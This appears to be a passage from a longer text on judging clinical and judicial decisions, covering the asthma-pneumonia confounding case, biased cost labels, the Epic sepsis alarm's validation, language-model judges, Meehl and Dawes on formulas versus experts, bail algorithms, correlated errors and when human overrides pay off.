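Working out who would benefit most from an intervention is a causal question, and developers usually avoid it by making an assumption. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, describes an example from American programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. Health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, so they only have to predict who those patients are.

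The assumption is often reasonable. A child with bacterial pneumonia gains far more from a hospital than a child with a cold. The formula for the 5% threshold also relies on the assumption, since missing a sick child does harm only if a referral would have helped her. The assumption is much less safe where treatment can't help the sickest patients or is itself dangerous.

### Why asthma looked safe

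In the mid-1990s, a large research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One of the methods produced rules that people could read, and one rule was that patients with a history of asthma were *less* likely to die.

Doctors on the project considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but they thought the pattern was probably real. Caruana and colleagues explain that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds that people with asthma probably pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner.

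Suppose that 20% of the patients with asthma would die at home but only 5% would die in intensive care (both figures are invented). Since nearly all of them went to intensive care, the records show a death rate of about 5%. That is lower than the rate of about 11% for all patients in the 2015 data, so the model marks them as low-risk. A hospital that trusts the model sends them home, where 20% die. The model has roughly estimated E[Y | do(intensive care), asthma], and the hospital has read it as E[Y | do(home), asthma].

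Testing the model on new records would not have revealed this error, because the asthma patients in those records had also gone to intensive care. A model that correctly treated asthma as dangerous would have done worse on the test.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which nobody could interpret. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers decided not to use them on patients. They knew several ways to fix the asthma error, but they worried about similar errors they couldn't see. For example, pregnant women might also have received unusually prompt care, which would have made them look safe to send home.

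The 2015 model gives each input its own graph, so a doctor can find and redraw the one for asthma. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly above those of the less readable methods in the comparison, so readability did not reduce accuracy here. The model again learned the asthma pattern. It also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, and Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause.

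This remedy is valuable, but it depends on someone noticing that a pattern is wrong. Doctors can spot the error about asthma because they all know asthma is dangerous, but they would probably miss a false pattern that matched their expectations. The records also can't show how far to raise the asthma graph, because so few asthma patients in them stayed at home. And wheezing was another of the 46 inputs, so it might still make the predicted risk somewhat too low after somebody had corrected the graph for asthma.

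### When the label stands in for something else

A model can also predict its label very well and still mislead if the label is a poor substitute for what people care about. Obermeyer and colleagues found this in software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra-care programmes. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people a year.

The researchers obtained the scores, inputs and later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified automatically. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups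 were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of qualifying patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The software did not use race as an input. It predicted how much each patient would cost the health system in the following year, and it did so accurately for both Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, mistrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Because the score was based on predicted cost, sick patients who had little spent on their care appeared healthy.

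Using cost as the label made some sense, because one aim of the programmes was to save money and insurers already have the figures. But when the researchers trained new models on different labels, Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% under a model that predicted cost and 26.7% under one that predicted chronic illnesses. Both models predicted both outcomes reasonably well. By picking the label, the developers had therefore settled much of the standard, as someone does by picking a threshold.

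A better label can still have some of the same flaw as the old one. A chronic illness enters a patient's record when a doctor diagnoses it, so people with poor access to doctors may also look healthier than they are when health is measured by recorded illnesses.

The feverish girl's clinic has the same problem. If her family lives a day's walk from the hospital, they may never get there, however ill she becomes. Because children from distant villages rarely enter hospital, a model trained on admissions could classify them as especially safe to send home.

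### The Epic sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, released a model in 2018 that warned staff about patients at risk. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) independently tested a sepsis prediction model in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, comparing its scores with patient outcomes in 38,455 past hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, a later review, reports that the AUC was 0.63, the alarm caught 33% of the cases, and 12% of the alarms were right. At these rates, about 70 patients in 1,000 stays would develop sepsis. The alarm would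 catch 23 of them, miss 47, and flag about 170 patients who didn't have it.

Epic had reported better figures, partly because of how it defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the Michigan team said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that the company had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so an alarm that relies on the order may come too late to be much use. The Michigan results came from one hospital system, and results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUC in outside tests of this version ranged from 0.47, worse than chance, to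 0.83.

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which each hospital tunes on data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 visits at four US health systems after the new version went live. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tests it on 198,494 visits in the Mass General Brigham system. The table compares the three studies, using Sepsis-3, a widely accepted clinical definition of sepsis, for the two from 2026.

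| | Version 1, Michigan | Version 2, four health systems | Version 2, Mass General Brigham |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 7% | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| AUC | 0.63 | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Sepsis cases caught | 33% | 60% (fixed for the comparison) | 82% |
| Alarms that were right | 12% | 13% to 26% | 11% |

Patients and thresholds differ from column to column, so the fairest comparison of the two versions is in the four-system study, which tested both on the same patients. Version 2 did better at every site. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 7% to 14% of version 1's alarms were correct, about half version 2's rate.

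The critics of 2021 were right about version 1, which they tested, but their numbers don't apply to version 2. In August 2025, Epic reported that more than 100 organisations still used version 1 and 95 used version 2.

Even the improved alarm gives roughly three to seven false alarms for each correct one. The 60% figure is also somewhat too high. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, and the study left out patients who developed sepsis during that time. They made up 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. If they are counted as misses, the alarm there caught about 42% of cases.

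Dutta and colleagues also tested the same scores against three official definitions of sepsis. These visits included 5,832 cases under one definition and 2,366 under another. The AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition, even though the patients and scores were the same. A hospital therefore has to decide what its alarm should detect before it can measure the alarm's accuracy.

### Outcomes nobody sees, and outcomes the alarm changes

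If a clinic refers every child with a risk above 5%, its records will contain no child above 5% who went home, so it can't learn from them whether a 7% cutoff would have been safe. Similarly, a bank never finds out whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan.

Missing outcomes can also hide cases that an alarm failed to catch. In the four-system study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors had taken a culture and given antibiotics. Patients whose sepsis nobody suspected or treated were therefore counted as not having it. If the alarm was also silent, the study recorded its silence as correct, so the data could not reveal any cases that both the doctors and the alarm missed. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and nobody knows how many such patients there were.

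A working alarm also changes the outcomes that people later use to test or retrain it. Suppose 100 children each have a 20% risk of becoming seriously ill at home. The alarm sounds for all of them, the hospital treats them early, and only 5 become seriously ill. The alarm now seems to have been wrong 95 times out of 100. If the developers retrain the model on these records, it will estimate the risk for such children at 5% and may stop raising alarms about them. This repeats the asthma error, but here the alarm itself prompted the treatment that made the risk look low.

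With sepsis the effect can go the other way. An alarm may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the definition of sepsis, so the alarm can help make its own prediction count as correct. Wong and colleagues accept that this may have inflated their results, but they doubt it did so by much, because the rate of recorded sepsis stayed about the same and all four health systems had already been using the older alarm.

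Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running the model silently, scoring every patient every 15 minutes without showing clinicians the scores. Their AUC of 0.89 lies within the range from the four-system study, which suggests that the inflation there was small. But when they kept only the scores from before a doctor first ordered a lactate test, an early sign of suspicion, the AUC fell to 0.75, although the average precision improved. Some of the model's skill at ranking patients seems to come from data that reflect the actions of doctors who are already worried.

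Silent tests are easiest before a hospital switches an alarm on. The four health systems couldn't run one, because their staff already depended on the alarms.

### How a language-model judge reaches a verdict

A language-model judge usually works without the fitting described above. It receives its criteria, the clinician's notes and perhaps a reference answer. It then calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, selects one and repeats this until it has written a verdict such as "red" or "4 out of 5". Some prompts make it write out its reasoning first.

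The model generates its words from patterns in an enormous amount of text rather than from a table of feverish children and their outcomes, so a safety score of 4 out of 5 does not represent an 80% probability of any outcome. Checking the score's reliability requires comparing it with patients' outcomes or experts' ratings.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 studies that used such judges. Nearly all the studies relied on written prompts, and only 6 gave the judge outside material, such as guidelines or patient records, to check against. Most of the judges graded the output of another AI system, which differs somewhat from assessing a nurse's decision. Where researchers compared the judges with human experts, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied widely between tasks.

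Some individual figures look impressive. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which five models rated answers to 270 medical questions on eight aspects of safety and agreed with human raters 68% to 99% of the time.

Raw agreement has the same weakness as raw accuracy, however. If experts consider 95 of 100 discharges safe, a judge that approves all 100 agrees with them 95% of the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa,

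κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement one would expect by chance, given how often each side approves. For this judge both are 0.95, so κ is 0. For safety-critical uses, one would also want to know how many of the 5 bad discharges a judge catches.

An AI judge's agreement with clinicians on one criterion is a poor guide to its agreement on another. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a comparison of five judges with clinicians, in which even the best judge matched the clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. It also cites a study of real cases in which the ratings of more than 400 physicians differed substantially from those of AI evaluators. It recommends testing a judge against physicians separately on each criterion, since a judge that is good at spotting missing facts may be bad at assessing whether a treatment is safe. For AI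 Consult, this would mean checking its red flags for missed diagnoses separately from its red flags for wrong doses.

The judges also make systematic errors. A review by Li and colleagues lists several: a judge may prefer whichever answer comes first, favour longer answers, overrate fluent but weak reasoning, or prefer text from a related model. Developers can reduce these errors by swapping the order of the answers, hiding which model wrote them and controlling their length. However, one study cited in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* found no preference for length when judges had criteria written for each question.

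Most of this evidence comes from comparisons between AI answers. If the same errors occur when judging clinicians' notes, a long, confident note could get a green flag more easily than "fever, runny nose, pulse 150", even if both describe the same child.

A judge can also make errors because of what it is shown. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted eight types of clinical error in the actions of AI agents that work with patient records, and tested whether six language models could find them. It points out that a judge can tell that an agent skipped a step if it sees the whole sequence of actions, but not if it sees only the final answer. A judge should also decline to give a verdict when it has too little information. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) notes that medical language models often fail to decline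 when answering questions, and leaves open whether judges do any better.

Some studies combine the votes of several judges to reduce errors, but this helps less when the judges make the same mistakes, as they often do. In the comparison with clinicians, pooling the five judges improved agreement only a little. Hill (2026), in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, cites a study of nine leading models whose combined verdicts held about as much information as two independent votes. If nine judges approve the girl's discharge, that should reassure the health worker much less than approval from nine doctors who had examined the girl separately.

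A judge's errors can also spread to systems trained on its scores. Doctor-R1, a medical AI agent, learned partly from a language-model judge that scored each of its turns, including for safety. If such a judge overrates fluent answers, training rewards the agent for fluency.

### Do people do any better?

People have many of these faults too. A doctor sees what happens to the patients she sends home but never learns how they would have done in hospital. She also learns from a biased sample, since families who lost trust in her may have gone elsewhere. Aiyer and colleagues found that people's ratings of a decision shift with its outcome even when they think the outcome shouldn't count.

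People don't reliably correct a machine's faults either. In the extra-care programmes, doctors had the final say on which patients to enrol, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the figure would have been 18.3% if patients with the same scores had been chosen at random, and 26.9% if those with the most predicted chronic illnesses had been chosen at each score. The doctors had corrected a small part of the bias, and a model with a better label would have corrected much more. Obermeyer didn't want health systems to give up on such software. According to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, his team worked with the developer on the problem, and he thinks people can't manage millions of health variables without AI.

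The asthma case is the best evidence on the other side. Doctors were suspicious of the rule because they knew how asthma affects the lungs, which the table of patients did not show. But people may not always have this advantage over machines. A language model is also trained on medical textbooks, and it might well flag a rule that treats asthma as protective. A hospital could use one to check a statistical model for similar rules, though it would probably miss errors that also appear in the textbooks.

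Randomised trials address the causal problem directly. If a clinic decides at random which of two similar children to refer, the outcomes of those sent home show what happens to such children without a referral, because no clinician's impression influenced the choice. Caruana and colleagues observe that randomising care in this way is usually unethical, and nobody would do it to a child who was struggling to breathe. It is easier to defend for children near the referral threshold, where good doctors disagree and the clinic most needs the answer.

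A trial would have to be very large. Suppose 0.3% of the children sent home come to serious harm, and referral would halve that. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the trial would need roughly 16,000 children in each group. Even then, it would only estimate the average effect of referral across all the children, and the effect on the girl might be different.

Testing the machine as a whole is more practical. This means comparing patients whose clinicians see its verdicts with patients whose clinicians don't. The comparison can show whether patients do better when the clinic uses the machine, though not whether any particular flag was right. The patients whose clinicians don't see the verdicts also provide a set of outcomes that the alarm hasn't altered. The Kenyan trial of AI Consult, which had a sobering result on treatment failures, made this kind of comparison. The four-system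 sepsis study didn't, so it can't show whether the alarm saved any lives.

Collecting better labels costs less than running a trial. The girl's clinic could phone every family a week after the visit and ask how the child is. The clinic would then learn of children who became very ill but never reached a hospital, whom a model trained on admissions would classify as healthy. It still wouldn't learn how the children it referred would have done at home.

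## The case for machines: consistency

Two doctors who read the same notes about the feverish girl may disagree about whether to send her home. The same doctor may send her home on a quiet morning but refer her at the end of a long shift. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) call unwanted variation between judgements of the same case "noise". A formula gives the same notes the same score every time, and this is probably the best general argument for letting machines apply a standard.

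### What noise costs

An evaluator's errors have two parts. Bias is the average error, and noise is the spread of the errors around that average, measured as a standard deviation. If one squares every error and takes the mean, the two parts simply add up:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose half the doctors on a large panel put a child's risk of serious illness 7 percentage points too high, and the other half put it 1 point too low. On average they are 3 points too high, and each doctor is 4 points away from that average. Their mean squared error is (49 + 1) / 2 = 25, which is 3² + 4².

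A machine with no noise that always overestimates by 4 points scores 16, which is better than the doctors' 25 even though the machine is more biased. If it always overestimated by 6 points, it would score 36, which is worse than the doctors. The break-even point is a bias of 5 points, so consistency can make up for only a limited amount of extra bias.

Noisy errors can harm individual patients even if they cancel out in a hospital's annual totals. If a doctor wrongly sends one child home, keeping another child on the ward overnight unnecessarily does nothing to help the first.

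A lower squared error doesn't guarantee better verdicts, though. Suppose the girl's true risk is 2% and the threshold for referral is 5%. Half the doctors estimate 9% and refer her, while the other half estimate 1% and correctly send her home. The machine with a bias of 4 estimates 6%, so it wrongly refers her and every other child like her, even though its squared error is smaller than the doctors' average.

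On the other hand, the machine's error is much easier to repair, because someone only has to subtract 4 points. But finding out that the number is 4 takes reliable data on outcomes. Kahneman and his co-authors point out that an organisation can measure noise without knowing any right answers, by giving several people the same case. A hospital could therefore remove all the noise it can measure and still have a bias it doesn't know how to detect.

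### How much people's verdicts vary

*Noise* reports an audit at an insurance company in which underwriters independently set premiums for the same five invented customers. The median difference between their premiums was 55%, about five times what most of the underwriters and executives had expected. The book also cites a study of radiologists reading mammograms, in which some missed no cancers and others missed half. Individual radiologists wrongly flagged anywhere from 1% to 64% of the healthy women.

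A recent study of heart scans found the same kind of spread between cardiologists. In severe aortic stenosis, a heart valve has narrowed so much that the patient may die without treatment. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, Playford, Brescacin and colleagues (2026) gave 200 ultrasound scans to five cardiologists from one American hospital department. An independent panel had already classed 100 of the scans as severe. When the cardiologists worked without software, the share of severe cases each one missed ranged from 6% to 54%.

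The software in the study, which works from measurements staff have already taken, flagged all 100 severe cases and 18 of the 50 moderate ones. It applies guideline thresholds, and the study used much the same thresholds to define a severe case, which makes the perfect result on severe cases less surprising. The panel had also replaced eight scans whose severity it could not settle. The software's maker sponsored the study.

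Each cardiologist also read scans with the software's output on the screen, but this barely reduced the variation. Agreement between the cardiologists (Cohen's kappa) rose from 0.641 to 0.667. This change is described as an improvement in the paper's abstract but reported as not significant in its results section. The share of severe cases caught rose from 79.4% to 83.8%, which could also have been chance. A machine's consistency helps patients only to the extent that people act on its verdicts, and none of the cardiologists consistently accepted the software's advice.

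### Experts against formulas

Psychologists have compared expert judgement with formulas since Paul Meehl's 1954 review, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which favoured the formulas. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* describes the two methods. In the clinical method, a person thinks informally about the facts and perhaps talks them over with colleagues. In the mechanical method, an equation or some other fixed procedure combines the facts.

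Twenty-five years later, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) found no study in which clinical judgement had beaten statistical prediction when both used the same coded facts. He then asked how bad a formula could be and still predict better than clinicians.

A linear model multiplies each fact by a weight and adds up the results. Dawes called a model "proper" if its weights are the ones that best fit past outcomes, and "improper" if they come from anywhere else. One improper method copies a judge by fitting a formula to her past predictions, then uses the formula in her place. The formula contains information about her habits but none about actual outcomes, so one would expect it to predict slightly less accurately than she does.

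A formula that copied an expert's judgments usually did better than the expert. In one study, 29 clinical psychologists tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients by their scores on a personality test, and 26 of them did worse than the formula that copied their judgments. The table shows four of the comparisons Dawes collected. Each number is a correlation between predictions and outcomes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

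| What was predicted | Judges | Formulas copied from judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best-fitting weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

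The usual explanation was that a judge has a sensible policy but applies it unevenly. She may believe that school grades matter more than test scores, but give grades less weight in one file because of an irrelevant detail. The copied formula applies her policy the same way to every file.

Dawes and a colleague checked this by choosing weights at random, fixing only the direction of each one (better grades always counted in a student's favour). The random formulas did about as well as the ones copied from the judges. So the judges' weights added very little, and most of the benefit came from looking at the right facts, counting them in the right direction and weighing them the same way every time.

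Crude weights work because many different weightings put cases in nearly the same order. Take two unrelated facts X and Y on the same scale. One formula counts Y double and the other counts X double, yet the correlation between their totals is

(1 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (1² + 2²) = 4/5 = 0.8.

Weights fitted to only a few past cases partly reflect coincidences in those cases. Dawes reports that a model needs 15 or 20 cases for each fact it weighs before fitted weights do better than equal weights on new cases.

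Experts are still needed to decide which facts to look at. In a study that Dawes cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded what they saw, and then rated how severe each case was overall. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the features the doctors had coded did.

Dawes's most practical example separates setting a standard from applying it. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new bullet, and civil liberties groups objected. Both sides argued about particular bullets. Two researchers instead asked the policymakers what a bullet should do, and they settled on stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and not endangering bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on all three. The policymakers couldn't agree on how much each criterion should count, so the researchers weighted them equally.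 The arithmetic was trivial, but it was possible only after the policymakers had said what they wanted. It identified a bullet that was better than the old one at stopping people and less likely to injure them, and the city council accepted it.

Later reviews support Meehl's conclusion, but by smaller margins than its admirers sometimes suggest. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues found that mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average across studies of health and behaviour. These methods did substantially better in only 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covers 67 studies of mental health practitioners, reports a "somewhat greater accuracy" for statistical methods.

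The philosophers Bishop and Trout conclude from this research that experts making high-stakes judgements would sometimes do better to defer to a formula simple enough for a clever eight-year-old to use.

That goes too far for most safety-critical work. In many of the classic studies, experts had to predict grades or diagnoses from the same short list of facts as the formula. A doctor seeing a patient has more information, and Meehl allowed that a person may know a decisive fact that the formula lacks, such as a broken leg. The formulas that beat the experts were also often poor predictors. When Dawes recommended one for choosing graduate students, a dean pointed out that it correlated only 0.4 with later ratings, against 0.2 for the admissions committee, and that "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes answered that explaining 16% of the variation is better than explaining 4%. He was right about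 choosing students, but a hospital deciding whether a machine may discharge children by itself needs to know that the machine is good, not just that it is better than a weak judge.

### The bail study

The best-known recent comparison comes from the courts. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained a model on New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, using only facts that judges had at the hearing. According to the results quoted in Chilton's *Judges as Referees*, following the model could have cut crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no more crime.

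Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if a judge had released them. A clinic has the same difficulty with the children it refers. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, calls this the selective labels problem. Kleinberg and colleagues partly got around it with a method that relies on noise, and would not have worked if the judges had all agreed. Some judges release many more people than others, and cases are assigned to judges largely by chance. The researchers could therefore start with the people whom lenient judges had released, use the model to pick some of them to jail, and compare the remaining crime with that under stricter judges.

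Another difficulty is that judges see things the model doesn't. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, write the two kinds of prediction as

machine: f(X)

judge: g(X, U, ε)

where X is the recorded facts, U is relevant information that only the judge has, such as a defendant's remorse or a gang tattoo, and ε is noise from things like fatigue. Replacing the judge with the machine removes ε, which is good, and removes U, which is bad. The argument from consistency assumes that the first effect is larger.

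UChicago Crime Lab (2024) later applied a method by the economist Ashesh Rambachan to the same New York data. The method assumes that a judge predicts accurately from the recorded facts plus whatever else she can see (U), then looks for release decisions that no such judge could have made. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of the judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This finding is much more limited than the figures on crime and jailing suggest, because the other judges may have been using good private information.

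Critics can also say that the judges had other goals. A judge who jails a man because she fears he will hurt someone looks mistaken if the score counts only missed court dates. Kleinberg and colleagues partly answered this objection by reporting that violent crime would also have fallen. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that judges may also weigh deterrence and retribution, which a prediction of misconduct doesn't measure.

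The large simulated gains haven't appeared in real courts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. This is weak evidence against full automation, because judges often override the scores and most courts use older, simpler formulas than the model in the study. But those formulas are not very accurate. A review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73 for six pretrial tools. *Psychological AI* reports that courts have consulted COMPAS, a commercial tool with more than 130 inputs, for over a million defendants, and that it predicts no better than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task.

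### The same error everywhere

When a single machine replaces many people, its errors stop being independent of one another. Suppose N evaluators each make an error with a standard deviation of s, and the correlation between any two of their errors is r. The variance of their average error is

s²[1 + (N − 1)r] / N.

With s = 4 and 100 evaluators, the variance of their average error is 0.16 if the errors are unrelated (r = 0), about 8 if r = 0.5, and 16 if r = 1. When r = 1, adding evaluators doesn't reduce the variance because they all make the same error, as when a hundred clinics run the same model on the same notes.

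Averaging several doctors' estimates also reduces noise. The panel of doctors, with a bias of 3 and noise of 4, scored 25. If the hospital averaged the estimates of four doctors picked at random, and their errors around the panel's average were independent, the score would fall to 3² + 4²/4 = 13, which beats the 16 scored by the machine with a bias of 4. If the correlation between the doctors' errors were 0.25, the two would tie at 16. Few clinics can spare four doctors for every child with a fever, which is a practical argument for machines. But for a rare and dangerous decision, such as a risky operation, consulting four doctors may be feasible.

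Shared errors do not increase the average number of mistakes. Suppose an unusual infection reaches 100 clinics, with one sick child in each, and any evaluator has a 10% chance of missing it. On average, 10 children go home untreated, whether the clinics' errors are independent or shared. If the errors are independent, the number missed is usually close to 10. If all the clinics use one model, there is a 90% chance that it catches every case and a 10% chance that it misses all 100.

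Even so, the shared error is worse, because when all 100 clinics miss the infection, none has a correct diagnosis that could alert the others. Second opinions lose their value for the same reason. Two independent evaluators who each miss 10% of cases will both miss only 1%, whereas asking the same model twice still leaves 10% of cases missed.

Different models' errors are not independent either. The nine language models in Hill's essay were together worth about two independent votes, which by the formula above implies a correlation of about 0.44 between their errors. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.3 independent ones.

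People share errors too. The five cardiologists caught 94% of the severe cases in which the pressure across the valve was high, but only 66% of those in which it was low. A second cardiologist from the same department would be most likely to miss the same cases as the first. A machine's shared error is also easier to correct, because a developer who finds it can fix it in every clinic with a single update, while retraining a hundred doctors could take years. But an update can also introduce a new error into every clinic overnight.

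Disagreement between people is also informative. If one doctor wants to refer the girl and another doesn't, they have good reason to examine her again. A formula always gives the same answer for the same inputs, so a hospital that relies on one loses this warning that a case is hard.

### Language-model judges can be noisy

Everything so far has assumed a machine with no noise. That assumption holds for a fixed rule or an ordinary statistical model, but often not for a language-model judge. Such a judge usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same notes can get a yellow flag on one run and a green flag on the next. Developers can remove most of this variation by making the model always choose the most probable word, but tiny rounding differences in the hardware can sometimes change which word that is. The flags can also change if a supplier replaces the model with a newer version.

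Suppose a judge flags the girl's discharge red on 80% of runs and green on the rest. Two runs will disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). If the clinic runs the judge five times and takes the majority verdict, that verdict is red about 94% of the time, and two majority verdicts disagree only about 11% of the time.

The majority vote is an improvement only if red is the right answer. If the girl should go home, a single run is correct 20% of the time and the majority vote only 6%. Repetition reduces the judge's noise but not its bias, so a clinic that tested only for repeatability would count the majority vote as an improvement in either case.

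Rerunning the same text is also an easy test of consistency. Two nurses will describe the same child in different words, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* warned that small changes to the text can completely change a judge's output. A judge could therefore give each nurse's notes the same flag on every run and still flag the two sets of notes differently. Before relying on a judge, a clinic can have several people write up the same patients and count how often the flags differ. It should compare the result with how often its own doctors disagree about those patients, since a somewhat inconsistent judge may still be more consistent than the staff.

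### Which cases are alike?

Consistency appeals to people partly because it seems fair. Two children with the same illness should get the same care, whichever doctor is on duty. But treating like cases alike requires knowing which cases are alike, and a machine treats two cases as alike when their inputs are the same.

The software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, which was used to identify patients for extra care, consistently gave the same result for the same record, but it underrated the needs of Black patients. Running the same record twice would not have revealed this problem.

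In a noise audit, everyone judges the same written case, so any disagreement must come from the people judging it. When two doctors on a ward treat apparently similar patients differently, the difference may be noise, or one of them may have noticed something that matters. It is often impossible to tell which from the records alone, and a manager who tries to eliminate all the variation will also eliminate some good judgement.

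If the machine's inputs leave out how far a family lives from the hospital, it will consistently make the same decision for a girl who lives across the road and a girl who lives a day's walk away, if their cases are otherwise the same. Adding distance improves the decisions only if distance ought to count, and whoever chooses the inputs has to decide that first.

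## Context that the record leaves out

In Paul Meehl's broken-leg example, a formula uses a man's age and habits to predict that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight. An observer who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the formula. The example offers a simple argument for letting people override machines.

The broken leg is an unusually easy case, though. The observer is certain that the leg is broken, and everyone agrees that it rules out a trip to the cinema. People who override machines in clinics and courts rarely have evidence this clear. A health worker may feel that the feverish girl "looks wrong" without knowing what she has noticed, or how often that look means serious illness. A defendant who seems sorry may be pretending. Meehl's example shows that some overrides are right, but a clinic also needs to know how often its own staff's overrides are right.

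### When overrides help

Let q be the share of overrides that are correct, g the gain from a correct one and l the loss from a wrong one. The average benefit of an override is then

q × g − (1 − q) × l.

This is positive when q × (g + l) is greater than l, so overrides help only if

q > l / (g + l).

If the gain and the loss are equal, more than half of the overrides have to be correct. In the clinic they are very unequal. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the share needed depends on the direction of the override:

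| Machine's verdict | Health worker's override | Gain if she is right | Loss if she is wrong | Share that must be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the girl home | Refer her | 19 | 1 | more than 5% |
| Refer the girl | Send her home | 1 | 19 | more than 95% |

A health worker's overrides can help in one direction and do harm in the other, even if she is equally accurate in both. Suppose she is right in 30% of her overrides, and a miss counts as much as 19 false alarms. If she refers 100 children whom the machine would have sent home, she prevents 30 misses and causes 70 false alarms, for a net benefit of 30 × 19 − 70 = 500. If she sends home 100 children whom the machine would have referred, she prevents 30 false alarms and causes 70 misses, for a net loss of 70 × 19 − 30 = 1,300.

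The 5% in the table equals the alarm threshold for a ratio of 19, because the health worker is making the same choice as the machine, with the same consequences. But she can estimate the girl's risk from everything she knows, while the machine has only its inputs.

An average across all overrides can hide differences between the reasons for them. Referrals made because a child seemed drowsy might be right 40% of the time, and those made because a father was insistent only 1% of the time. Together they could easily pass the 5% mark, although the clinic would do better to keep the first kind and discourage the second. A clinic can separate them if it records the reason for each override.

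### Judges who override a risk score

Measuring q is hard because nobody sees what would have happened without the override. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) made one careful attempt in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date and of being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges could override it and had information it didn't use, such as a detailed description of the charges. By law they could consider only the risk of misconduct, which weakens the objection that they were pursuing other goals.

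A judge may override the algorithm because she wants to release more people, even if she agrees with how it ranks them. The researchers therefore compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. At equal release rates, for each defendant a judge jails against the algorithm's ranking, she releases another against it. Such a swap can prevent one case of misconduct or cause one, so g and l are equal, and more than half of the swaps that make a difference have to be right. The study doesn't estimate q, but it does estimate which judges had a q above one half.

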